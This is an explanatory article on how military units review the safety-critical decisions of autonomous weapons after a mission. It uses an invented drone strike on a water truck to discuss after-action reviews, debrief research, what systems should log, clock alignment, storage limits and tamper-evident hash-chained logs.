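# How military commanders review the safety-critical decisions of autonomous systems after a mission

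## What is reviewed after a mission, and who reviews it

In a post-mission review of an autonomous system, a military commander establishes what the machine did without a person approving each step, why it did so, and whether the people who set its limits and sent it out decided well. Much of the procedure carries over from the reviews armed forces held before they had such machines, but the sources of evidence differ. A pilot who fired at the wrong vehicle can explain what she saw, even if her memory is poor or her account self-serving. When software picked the vehicle, the commander has to work from records, the software itself, and the people who prepared and watched the mission, who may all have been unaware of the vehicle.

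Autonomous weapons predate the present interest in AI. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins its short history of them with the Mk-24 "Fido", an American torpedo of 1943 that listened for German submarines and homed in on them. By the 1980s, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air defence systems each had a mode in which they could select and engage incoming aircraft and missiles while an operator stood by to override them.

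### What counts as autonomous

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses some of its actions without a person approving each one. An unarmed supply drone that picks its own way round a hill is one example. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the American law and security journal Just Security.

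A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes targets while people decide whether to attack. In a 2026 example from a contributor to The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Even under this time pressure, a person makes the decision, and reviewers can question that person afterwards.

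The most important distinction for a reviewer is whether a person picked the target or the machine picked it from a class of targets. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs American use of such weapons, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not, so a weapon allowed to attack any tank of that model counts as autonomous. Government experts working under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons made nearly the same distinction in September 2026. Their chair explained, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, that a weapon is not excluded from their working definition just because people set the class of target, if the system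 itself determines which members of the class to engage.

Neither text is settled international law. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review its directive within 90 days. In November the states party to the convention gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

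The UN definition is based on what a system is capable of doing. That may suit a treaty, but it is too coarse for reviewing a single mission, because the same machine can run in several modes. Anduril, an American manufacturer, builds a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises. Yet according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. Reviewers therefore need to know early in the review which mode the machine was in during the mission and who selected it.

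Reviewers examine the system's safety-critical decisions, which are choices that can, if wrong, kill or injure people or destroy property that the force should have spared. ("Decision" is shorthand for the software computing an output from its inputs and the machine acting on it.) Firing a missile is an obvious example, but many of these decisions are not attacks. An air defence battery that mistakes an incoming missile for a friendly aircraft and holds fire can lead to as many deaths as one that shoots down an airliner. A drone that swerves to avoid one aircraft may enter the path of another. When the radio link fails, a drone may turn for home, circle, land or carry on, and any of these can be wrong. A drone flying straight home may cross a helicopter route, and one that lands may leave a live warhead where someone could find it.

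Such choices are easy to overlook. A strike leaves wreckage and usually leads to a complaint, but a missed target may appear only in the event log, the time-stamped record of what the system sensed and computed, what orders it received, and what it did. Such choices also fall partly outside the rules written for weapons, because the American directive does not apply to unarmed platforms.

### An invented mission

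The worked examples from here on use an invented mission. A commander wants to destroy enemy radar trucks, and the unit launches one armed drone to spend 20 minutes searching a 2 km by 2 km box for them. Before launch, people fix the mission settings, which are limits such as the area, the duration, the target type and the minimum confidence score, here 0.85. The drone's classifier, the software that labels what the sensors pick up, attaches a confidence score to each label. This score is not by itself the probability that the label is right. There is a no-strike zone around a village, and a supervisor monitors the drone over a radio link and can call off an attack.

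At minute 11 the link fails, but the drone keeps searching. At minute 13 it strikes a water truck that its classifier has labelled a radar truck, with a score of 0.91.

This drone is an autonomous weapon under both the American and UN definitions, because the commander named a type of vehicle and the drone found the particular one. A similar real weapon is LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the United States developed after the Gulf War of 1991 to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles out, search an area of 62 square miles (some forty times the area in the invented mission) and destroy any target whose signature matched its library. The tests succeeded, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded the weapon because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area grew or the search went on longer.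 A data link to an operator, like the one the invented drone loses, would have helped, but it would have cost more and given the enemy another point to attack.

Under the American directive, the strike on the water truck is an "unintended engagement", a use of force against something that the commanders and operators did not mean to target. That does not establish that the drone malfunctioned, since it fired within its 20 minutes at a vehicle whose score cleared the minimum. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a weapon to break off an engagement or request operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. The requirement does not name a lost link as one of those constraints. Whether this drone should have stopped at minute 11 therefore depends largely on what the people who launched it had set it to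 do if the link was lost, or whether they had considered that possibility.

### Three decisions behind one strike

The commander had some time before launch to choose the mission settings, using intelligence about the area and whatever the unit knew about the drone's performance. The supervisor decided minute by minute whether to intervene, but could do so only while the link worked and only based on what the screen displayed. The drone chose to attack that vehicle at minute 13. If reviewers treat these as one decision, they will probably fix the wrong thing or blame the wrong person.

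The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* states that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. In the invented mission, the decision to judge is therefore the commander's decision to let a machine attack whatever it took for a radar truck, in that box, during those 20 minutes, at 0.85 or above. The commander never decided to attack a water truck. Good settings do not make up for poor supervision, either. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an essay on the practical limits that armed forces might place on these weapons, argues that human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control while the weapon is in use.

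The classifier made an error in the invented mission, but the more important mistake may have been the commander's earlier choice of where to send the drone. Suppose (the figures are made up) that the classifier gives at least the minimum score of 0.85 to 90 per cent of radar trucks and 5 per cent of other trucks. In a box with one radar truck and two others, it will on average clear 0.9 radar trucks and 0.1 other trucks for attack, so one in ten of the vehicles it clears is the wrong one. If the box held twenty other trucks instead of two, it would on average clear 1.0 wrong vehicles, more than half of the total. The software and the minimum score are the same in both cases, and only the place the commander chose is different. A review that looked only at the classifier would lead engineers to repair it even though it had performed exactly as it did in testing.

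The supervisor's part is just as easy to misread. If the log contains no command to abort, the supervisor looks inattentive, but the link failed at minute 11 and no command could have reached the drone after that. If the drone had begun to follow the truck at minute 9, the supervisor would have had two minutes to look at the picture and call off the attack. The drone's behaviour after the link failed looks like its own decision, and it may be, but it may equally result from an option that somebody selected before launch or a factory default that nobody in the unit knew about.

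Some errors don't show in a mission's outcome. If a supervisor calls off a bad attack, the mission appears to have gone well, and the classifier is used the next day with the same fault. If the drone gives a real radar truck a score of 0.80, too low to attack, and flies on, the unit hears that the search box was empty and may well blame the intelligence officer who reported trucks there.

The word "failure" does not help much either, because a commander can report that a system failed without identifying whose decision went wrong. The American directive's definition of the term includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations.

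Real cases also mix human and software decisions. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India, which summarised an investigation by The New York Times, operators directed the drone towards the station and software on board then chose the precise target, probably propane tanks. This account is based on wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian officers and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If it is right, an inquiry confined to the software would miss the operators' decision to direct the drone towards the station, which put the civilians in danger.

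There is no agreement on whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drones used in Libya acted autonomously. After a 2021 UN report on their use against convoys and retreating fighters, some analysts concluded that they had. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

A commander's decision can also become outdated while the weapon is in the air. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is unclear how far the commander's approval still covers what they hit, or how anyone would assign responsibility for an unlawful attack. The commander's choice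 was sound when made, and the drones may identify each tank correctly, but the situation changed in between.

People can mistake a water truck for something else without any software involved, so reviewers would also be wrong to presume from the start that the machine is the most likely cause of an error. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those misidentifications. This is not evidence that today's classifiers do better.

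### Who reviews, and for what purpose

Four sets of people may look at the same mission:

- The crew, who prepared, launched and supervised the system, usually go over it first, in an after-action review, the unit's structured discussion of what they meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change.
- The unit commander leads or receives that review and decides whether to report the matter upwards.
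- Higher headquarters can compare missions across units, change the rules for all of them, or order a formal investigation, an inquiry that establishes facts and often responsibility.
- An outside investigator comes from beyond the chain of command that ran the mission, with less at stake in the answer and less knowledge of the system.

The unit commander may be tempted to blame the classifier, because one of the decisions under review is often the commander's own. Any one unit may also see only a handful of strikes, which limits what it can notice. Under a proposal in The Cove, the unit would file a review record after every strike made on a machine's recommendation, listing the model's name, its confidence, the checks that people made and any doubts about the training data. The formation above would collect these records. The proposal is for Australian units and concerns decision support,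 but the reasoning also applies to autonomous weapons.

Reviews serve to learn, to decide on further use of the system, and to assign responsibility, and these purposes call for different amounts of proof. In the invented mission, the crew can learn at once that some water trucks score above 0.9. The commander can ground the drone that evening on suspicion alone, without knowing whose decision was at fault. Assigning blame takes more proof. Blame falls on people, because humans and not machines remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force, according to the ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*. The American directive also requires appropriate care from those who authorise such weapons, direct their use or operate them. To fault any of these people, a reviewer has to show what that person decided and what they knew at the time. By the time of the review, everyone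 knows that the vehicle was a water truck, and hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was, makes it hard to remember that nobody knew this at minute 13.

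## How a unit runs the review

The crew in the invented mission would most likely start with an after-action review. The US Army devised this kind of discussion in the 1970s for training exercises, and other services and countries later adopted it. The Army designed it for human units, so a crew that uses it for an autonomous system has to change some of the steps.

### From the umpire to the discussion

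Before the 1970s, umpires decided who had won a mock battle. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how an umpire would judge an assault on a defended position by the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire lectured the troops on the result and their mistakes. Soldiers resented these critiques and often did not believe them, because they rested largely on opinion.

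Better records of who had shot whom allowed the Army to run a different kind of review. In 1973 it fielded a training system for infantry squads in which every soldier had a number on his helmet and a telescope on his rifle. To hit an opponent, a soldier read the man's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. In early trials of such systems, participants began meeting of their own accord to work out what had happened. Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Institute developed a procedure for these meetings, drawing also on the work of S. L. A. Marshall, a historian who had questioned soldiers in groups straight after combat in the Second World War.

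Line officers took about a decade to fully accept the new after-action review, and the Gulf War was the turning point, according to David Garvin's *Learning in Action* (2000). The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center reprinted that part of the book as *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*.

The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides the review into four parts, which are the same in training and in operations. Participants review what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, decide what was right or wrong, and work out how to do the task differently next time. A facilitator asks open questions and does not tell the soldiers what was good or bad. Anyone with something useful to add is expected to speak, and nobody is assumed to have all the answers because of rank. The group focuses on what went wrong, not who was responsible, and if it has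 to mention someone, it uses their post ("the platoon leader") instead of their name. It does not rate the event as a success or a failure.

A review can be simple. In one of the Army's examples, a squad leader who has just destroyed an enemy observation post goes over the fight with the squad, using pinecones to represent the soldiers.

### Reviewing an autonomous mission

For an autonomous system, the first part of the review has to begin before launch. A platoon's written order usually states what the platoon was supposed to do, but an order to destroy radar trucks in a certain box leaves out most of the situations a drone may meet there. The crew should therefore write on one sheet what they expect the drone to do in the situations they can foresee. For the invented mission, the sheet would list the vehicles the crew expect in the box, what the drone will do if the link fails, and what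 would make the supervisor call off an attack. A sheet written after the strike would be open to hindsight bias.

The sheet also helps to separate two mistakes that look the same in the event log. If it has the line "link lost: return home", the drone departed from the plan by searching for two minutes after the link failed, and someone has to find out whether the mission settings matched the sheet. If the sheet has no line about a lost link, the mistake was in the planning, and the crew can fix it the same day.

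When the mission ends, someone should copy the event log, the mission settings and the recording of the supervisor's screen before anybody loads the next mission, and note who made the copies and when. They should keep the radio conversations with these copies, timed to the same clock. Morrison and Meliza describe an early system for reviewing tank simulator exercises that could not replay radio traffic in step with the vehicles' movements, which seriously hampered efforts to work out what had happened.

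Each crew member then gives an account alone, in writing or to a recorder, before anyone plays the mission recording. This departs from the Army's usual method, in which people share their observations from the start. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007), a study for the U.S. Army Research Institute, says one advantage of group discussion is that participants' memories complement each other. That is useful in training, but after a real strike the reviewers also need to know what each person knew at the time, which is hard to recover once people have combined their memories. The recording can show that the link failed at minute 11, but not whether the supervisor noticed the truck at minute 9 or what he took it for. After watching the footage, he may honestly remember noticing something that was on his screen but that he missed at the time.

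Accounts from memory contain mistakes, and a nervous supervisor may suspect that someone will use those mistakes against him. The crew should therefore be able to add to their accounts after watching the recording, and the unit should keep both versions. A few open questions are enough: what did you expect, what did you see, what worried you, and what could you still have done about it? The meta-analysis discussed below did not compare different orders of taking accounts, so the case for taking them before the crew watches the recording is based on reasoning about memory, not a measured benefit.

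The crew can now compare the sheet, the log and the accounts. The Army suggests organising this chronologically, by function (useful for staff sections), or around a few key events when time is short. Chronological order suits a single drone that struck at minute 13. In a formal training review, the commander of the opposing force explains his own plan, which the Army considers critical for finding out why the unit did well or badly. After a real strike, nobody from the other side attends. The crew also can't question the drone, so they have to rely on its log. A battle damage assessment, which estimates in stages what a strike hit and what effect it had, supplies a little of what people on the ground could have told the crew.

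Finding causes takes more patience than finding discrepancies. In Morrison and Meliza's fictional example, a tank company loses a platoon as it crosses open ground because another platoon did not provide covering fire. Through further discussion, the company learns that the other platoon had reached its position late, so it looks for better ways to coordinate fire with movement. In the invented mission, "the classifier got it wrong" is a similarly incomplete explanation. The crew can ask why they chose that box, who knew that water trucks used the road, and what the supervisor could see before the link failed. They cannot work out by discussion why the software produced a score of 0.91, so the facilitator should write that down as a question for engineers and stop the group from guessing.

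Finally, the unit names the person responsible for each change. The Army's usual remedies are more training and revised standing procedures, which work for people. A crew can alter its launch sheet or choose a different box, but it cannot retrain a classifier. If the manufacturer has to make the change, the unit still needs to assign someone to request it and report back by a set date.

Salter and Klein cite a handbook from the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana that suggests spending a quarter of the session on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix it. In a 40-minute session, that is only ten minutes for the facts. A disputed strike will need more than that, which is another reason to collect the accounts and line up the records beforehand.

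### Whether debriefs help

According to Morrison and Meliza, the early Army trials showed that the new training programmes worked, but researchers did not evaluate the after-action review separately from the rest of the training. The trials therefore established little about the review itself.

The best-known figure for the effect of debriefs comes from Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, who in 2013 pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, with a total sample size of 2,136. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average results with and without a debrief, divided by the standard deviation. The average *d* was 0.67, which they describe as an improvement of about 25 per cent. If results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.67 puts the average debriefed team ahead of about 75 per cent of the teams without a debrief, 25 percentage points above the middle. The other percentages in their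 paper fit the same conversion. The 25 per cent figure does not mean that debriefed crews hit 25 per cent more targets or make 25 per cent fewer errors.

Three studies had very large effects, between 2.83 and 4.71. Without them, the average effect falls to 0.54, which is still a substantial gain for sessions that averaged about 18 minutes. Longer sessions were not measurably more effective.

Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the teams that performed better might have done so anyway. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli think this is unlikely to explain the result, because studies that compared a team with its own earlier performance gave similar results to those that used a separate control group. The choice of measure made more difference, with an average effect of 0.58 for objective measures and 1.07 for ratings.

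Keiser and Arthur later pooled 61 studies and found a larger average effect of 0.79 (reported in Muñoz, 2022). The two figures are not directly comparable, because Keiser and Arthur counted several kinds of training outcome, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance. The Australian Catholic University, which summarises both analyses for teachers of health workers, gives Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's earlier analysis only a modest rating for overall quality because its studies varied in design and their results differed widely.

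The two analyses also disagree about recordings. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that reviews had almost the same effect with video or similar aids (0.66) as without them (0.62), though only six samples lacked such aids. Keiser and Arthur found that objective records of performance consistently made reviews more effective. A unit still needs the recording of a strike to establish the facts, but it should not assume that the crew will learn more by watching it for longer.

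A good facilitator may matter more than the footage. Debriefs with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without one, but the 0.25 comes from only two samples.

### How far this carries over to machines

The studies measured all of these effects on people. They give good reason to expect that reviews improve how people plan and supervise autonomous missions, but no reason to expect the machine itself to improve. A supervisor who realises in a review that he looked away too often may watch more closely next time, but the drone's classifier will treat the next water truck as it treated the last one until somebody changes the software or the settings.

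I think a second gap matters more for this subject. The performance studies measured how people did after a debrief, not whether the debrief had correctly identified what went wrong. A crew might agree on the wrong cause, become more careful in general and do better next time. That would be good enough for training, but not for a commander who has to decide whether the drone can fly again tomorrow.

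Little has been published on how to review mixed teams. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted the after-action review so that one person could assess an AI agent. It found that the closest earlier research on manned and unmanned teams dealt with the technology needed to support a review, not with how to run one. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, which covered 91 studies, found that technology was typically part of the exercise, helping people to perform the task itself.

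Recent U.S. Army guidance still focuses on human performance. The Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announces a new circular on after-action reviews, including their use in combat to apply lessons quickly, but does not mention drones or robots. The Army's Quick-Fire system turns observations from exercises, experiments and operations into lessons for the wider force, which could help a crew whose problem has already turned up in another unit.

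In his master's thesis, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) concludes that autonomous weapons erode accountability in the reviews that follow their use. He draws on three policy documents and eleven interviews with Dutch military stakeholders. Eleven interviews cannot establish how common the problem is, but they are a reason not to assume that an army with a strong culture of responsibility will conduct these reviews well.

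### Thirteen hours of video

One drone is easy to review, but a large group can record more video than a unit has time to watch. If a unit launched 40 drones for 20 minutes each, they would bring back 13 hours and 20 minutes of video. Four people sharing the footage would each have to watch for 3 hours and 20 minutes, while the Army allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon's entire review. Two such missions a day would produce more than 26 hours of video.

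The crew can save much of this time by starting with a table. Morrison and Meliza point out that someone could watch a replay of a 15-minute tank engagement just to learn that only two of the four tanks had fired, when a table of rounds fired would show this at once. For the drones, a table with one row per flight could list the highest confidence score and any strike, lost link or departure from the launch sheet. Reviewers would then use the table to choose which parts of the video to watch.

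Suppose the table picks out one event on each of 20 flights, and each event needs three minutes of video. Watching the clips takes an hour, but they will mostly show events the software registered as important. If a drone flew past a real radar truck and gave it a score of 0.30, there may be no strike or warning to put in the table. The reviewers should also watch some of the 20 uneventful flights in full, chosen at random so that nobody can avoid an awkward one.

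Four full flights take another 80 minutes, which brings the total to 2 hours and 20 minutes. If one of the 20 uneventful flights contains a missed truck, the reviewers have a one in five chance of picking that flight. If five do, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 72 per cent. A small sample is therefore reasonably good at catching a common fault and poor at catching a rare one. Even when the reviewers pick the right flight, someone has to notice the truck on the screen. The unit should record which flights nobody watched, because otherwise a later reader may assume that all 40 were free of faults.

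Reviews still take work to prepare when the data is better. In interviews cited by Salter and Klein, experienced Army trainers wanted every available aid, while less experienced ones feared that too much information would overwhelm them. Salter and Klein also warn that more digital systems will make reviews harder to prepare. A crew with a detailed log may spend its session scrolling through it.

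### Rank, blame and the next launch

Even trained facilitators find it hard to keep quiet. Salter and Klein observed 40 platoon and company reviews at the Joint Readiness Training Center and found that many of the most capable facilitators gave too much information, which turned the discussion into a lecture. Some relied too heavily on prepared slides and felt they had to cover everything. Salter and Klein also cite an earlier examination of taped reviews, which found high participation by unit members in only 25 per cent of them. In another study of six taped reviews, leaders made 1,959 comments and asked only 354 questions. Units took part most when their leader asked the most questions.

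Rank makes this worse when the person leading the review also chose the mission settings. A junior operator may know that the search box was badly placed but prefer to talk about the classifier to avoid offending the leader. The simplest remedy is for someone else to lead. When the Army uses an outside facilitator, it prefers one who ranks at least as high as the unit's leader, but tells commanders to put relevant experience first if they cannot have both. For a drone crew, a sergeant who has operated the same system is probably a better choice than a major who has not. If the commander has to lead, he can speak last and start with the settings he chose. The Army also has the facilitator leave at the end so that the soldiers can talk among themselves.

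Referring to posts instead of names offers little protection in a small crew, because everybody knows who "the supervisor" was. The fear may also be justified. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only debriefs meant for learning, not punishment, and they note that people who expect a rating to have punitive consequences become more defensive and less willing to share information. Their encouraging results are therefore weak evidence about a review whose notes might end up in a disciplinary case. A commander who cannot promise that the notes will stay within the unit should tell the crew so before the first question. If the strike may have killed civilians, he should invite the crew to speak freely only after he has decided whether to report it.

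When another launch is due within the hour, most units will shorten the review or skip it. Shortening it is easier to defend, since the average debrief in the research took only about 18 minutes. The crew can copy the data, give their separate accounts and discuss only the events that affect the next flight, such as the lost link in the invented mission. The rest can wait until the evening if the unit sets a time and keeps the records untouched. Under the Army's guidance on delayed retraining, soldiers must know that they have not yet met the standard. Similarly, a drone crew should know which faults are still unexplained when it launches again, and the commander should decide whether the drone can fly with those faults.

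## What the system and its operators must record

A crew can copy only the data that the system stored, and its designers decided most of what it would store before the unit received it. They may have chosen that data for testing and maintenance, rather than to help a commander explain why the system destroyed a water truck. The unit can add some records of its own, such as the launch sheet and a recording of the supervisor's screen, but it cannot recover data that the system never stored, such as a confidence score.

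### What each record settles

| Record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | What the machine could have detected, and whether a trained person would have recognised the vehicle |
| Tracks and labels, with confidence scores | Which objects the software followed, what it took them for, and when that changed |
| Rejected alternatives | How close other labels came, and which vehicles the drone left alone |
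| Software and model version | Whether the drone ran the software that engineers had tested |
| Mission settings | Which limits applied, and whether the drone kept to them |
| Operator inputs and screens | What the supervisor could see, and what he did |
| Link status | Whether a command could have reached the drone |
| Weapon release | When and where the drone fired, at which track, and after which checks |
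| Intelligence behind the order | Why people expected a target there, and how old their information was |

The system must record the scores of the labels it rejected, because the winning score alone may not show whether another label came close. Many classifiers force the scores for all labels to add up to one, so a score of 0.91 for "radar truck" leaves 0.09 for all the others combined. Other classifiers score each label separately, so the same vehicle could get 0.91 as a radar truck and 0.88 as a water truck.

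The supervisor's screen needs its own recording. The drone's log can show that the drone sent a picture, but the picture may have arrived late or been hidden behind another window.

Units can easily forget to record the intelligence behind an order, because the drone doesn't store it. After a strike on a school, the technology scholar Kevin Baker largely blamed old information in the Maven Smart System, targeting software built by the American company Palantir. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Baker said that the school had stopped being part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound by 2016, and that people had failed to update a database. This is Baker's argument, not the finding of an inquiry. If he is right, a perfect log of the software's behaviour might show nothing wrong, because the software would have processed the entry correctly. In the invented mission, the unit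 should therefore keep the report that placed radar trucks in the box, along with the date when somebody last saw them there, not just the date when a clerk entered the report.

The unit also needs a record of who had the authority to choose the settings. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal registry for AI agents, which they define broadly enough to include autonomous weapons. They point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Similarly, a drone's log may show that a certain account set the minimum score to 0.85, but not whether the officer using the account was entitled to do so. The unit therefore has to keep the signed order with the settings file.

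### A log for the invented mission

The log below is invented, like the mission. Times are in minutes and seconds from launch.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | Launch. Software 4.2, classifier 17. Box 2 km by 2 km, duration 20 min, target radar truck, minimum score 0.85, no-strike zone loaded. If link lost: continue search |
| 09:04 | Track 7 opened. Radar truck 0.41, other truck 0.38 |
| 09:06 | Track 7 sent to supervisor's screen |
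| 10:20 | Track 7: radar truck 0.78, other truck 0.15. Below minimum |
| 11:00 | Link lost. No abort command received |
| 12:20 | Track 7: radar truck 0.91, other truck 0.06. Above minimum |
| 12:48 | Track 7 inside box, outside no-strike zone |
| 13:02 | Weapon released at track 7 |
| 13:09 | Impact. Track 7 closed |
| 20:00 | Search ended |

Reviewers can settle several questions from the log within a minute. The drone attacked inside its box and within its 20 minutes, and the score was above the minimum. It kept searching after the link failed because it had been set to do so, so the reviewers should next question the people who prepared the mission. The log also contains evidence in the supervisor's favor. The track appeared on his screen 1 minute and 54 seconds before the link was lost, but the score was below the minimum throughout that time, so there was no attack to call off.

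The log, though, describes a successful attack on a radar truck. It has no record of a water truck because the drone never identified one. Reviewers can learn of the error only from another source, such as the battle damage assessment or people on the ground.

The log also doesn't show whether somebody chose "continue search" or whether it was the factory setting. A "set by" field containing an account name or the word "default" would show this and would take little effort to add. The reviewers also can't tell whether the supervisor looked at track 7, or why its score rose from 0.41 to 0.91 in just over three minutes. If the camera filmed a real radar truck that the software never detected, there would be no track and therefore no log entry.

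### Clocks

These times are useful only if the reviewers can compare them with times from the supervisor's station, the radio recorder and any other aircraft. Differences between the clocks at the start cause more trouble than drift, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts too little to matter on a short flight. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains 0.024 seconds in 20 minutes and about 1.7 seconds in a day.

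GPS, the American satellite navigation system, runs on its own time, which is 18 seconds ahead of civil time (UTC). Suppose that a drone logs events in GPS time, its supervisor's station logs them in UTC, and someone converts both logs to minutes and seconds since launch by subtracting the same launch time, without correcting for the offset. The station's log shows the supervisor sending an "abort" command at 10:55, and the drone's log shows the link failing at 11:00. The drone therefore appears to have had five seconds to receive the command and to have failed to act on it. On the drone's clock, however, the supervisor sent the command at 11:13, when the link was already down, so the command could not have reached the drone.

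Crews can guard against mismatched clocks by sending a test message before launch and noting the time that each device gives it. They should repeat the test after landing if they can, since jamming may have cut the drone off from satellite time during the flight. They should leave the original time stamps unchanged and write the correction in a separate column, so that a reviewer can check it.

### Storage and bandwidth

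Text takes up little storage. If the drone follows ten objects and records 200 bytes about each of them ten times a second, a 20-minute flight produces 24 megabytes, so lack of storage is a poor reason to leave out scores or rejected alternatives.

Images are harder to send home because they take up far more space. A high-definition colour camera taking 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes of uncompressed data a second, or 224 gigabytes in 20 minutes. Sending that over a link of 5 megabits per second would take more than four days. Compressed to fit the link, the same video takes up 750 megabytes, but compression discards detail. If the classifier worked on the original images, engineers who later feed it the compressed video may get a different score. The drone therefore has to store the originals on board, and the unit loses them if the drone doesn't come back.

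Designers can save storage space with event-triggered recording. The drone keeps the last 30 seconds of full-quality images in memory that it constantly overwrites, and saves them permanently when something important happens.

The choice of trigger needs care. If the trigger is the release of the weapon at 13:02, the saved images begin at 12:32, after the score passed the minimum at 12:20. The reviewers would have pictures of the attack but none of the moment when the software reclassified the truck. If the drone instead saves its memory when a score passes 0.85 and keeps recording until the track closes, the images run from 11:50 to 13:09 and fill about 15 gigabytes.

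No such trigger will catch a radar truck that scores 0.30. The drone can also store one full-quality frame every second, regardless of triggers, so that reviewers have at least some pictures of vehicles the software ignored. This adds about 7.5 gigabytes per flight, bringing the total to around 22 gigabytes, a tenth of the full recording.

### Detecting changes to the log

After a bad strike, several people may have reason to want the log changed. Somebody might replace "continue search" with "return home" in the first entry, which would make the drone look faulty and the crew look careful.

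Chained hashes can expose such a change. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different string. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

*hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, followed by entry n)*

Here *H* is the hash function. If someone alters the first entry of the sample log, its hash and those of the nine entries after it no longer match.

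A competent forger would recalculate all ten hashes, so someone else must hold a copy of at least one. The drone could send its latest hash over the radio link every ten seconds. In the invented mission, this would protect the first four entries, including the settings, because the ground station would have received a hash covering them before the link failed. The six later entries, which include the strike, would exist only on the drone until it landed, and anyone who reached it first could rewrite them. The crew should therefore give the final hash to someone outside the unit straight after landing. A chip in the drone that signs each entry with a secret key makes forgery harder, since the forger would also need the key.

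A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the drone wrote it, or since an outsider received the hash. If a sensor was faulty or a clock was wrong, the chain preserves the error.

### Retention, secrecy and the manufacturer

Complaints about a strike may arrive weeks later, when the unit has flown hundreds of other missions. A unit that launched 40 drones twice a day would make 2,400 flights in 30 days. At 22 gigabytes per flight, it would need about 53 terabytes of storage, compared with 538 terabytes for full recordings. A sensible rule would let units delete images from uneventful flights after a fixed period, keep the much smaller text logs for years, and forbid deletion once somebody has reported possible harm. If the period is 30 days, investigators who receive a complaint in the sixth week about a flight that seemed uneventful will have only the text logs.

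Some reviewers may lack the clearance to see parts of the log. An enemy could use raw images and target signatures to learn how to fool the system, so an army will classify them. The settings, link status and operator commands are often less sensitive. If the system stores them in a separate file, reviewers can start with that file and ask a cleared specialist about the rest.

The manufacturer may hold the most important records. Some logs are readable only with the company's own software, and the company may have replaced the classifier used on the mission with a newer one. A commander who suspects a fault in the product then has to ask its maker for the evidence. The government should prevent this when it signs the contract, by requiring the data, the means to read them and an archived copy of every model version flown.

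### Principles and duties

Armed forces have adopted many statements in favour of traceability, the ability to follow a result back to its causes. These statements do not guarantee a duty to log, which is narrower and obliges someone to make sure that a system keeps particular records of each mission. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, advice that grew out of a US government commission, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) observed that high-level principles can be difficult to turn into concrete actions.

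The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which its 2023 directive applies to AI in weapons, call for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" and design documents. This wording covers how people build and document a system, but does not specify which events a drone must record in flight. NATO's 2021 principles say AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and the British ethical principles behind JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, say they should be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". A good log would help satisfy all three sets of principles, but none of this wording is specific enough for an engineer to derive the sample log from it.

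The UN talks also have not yet created a duty to log, because states are still working on an instrument. The review record described in The Cove is far more concrete, but it is one contributor's proposal.

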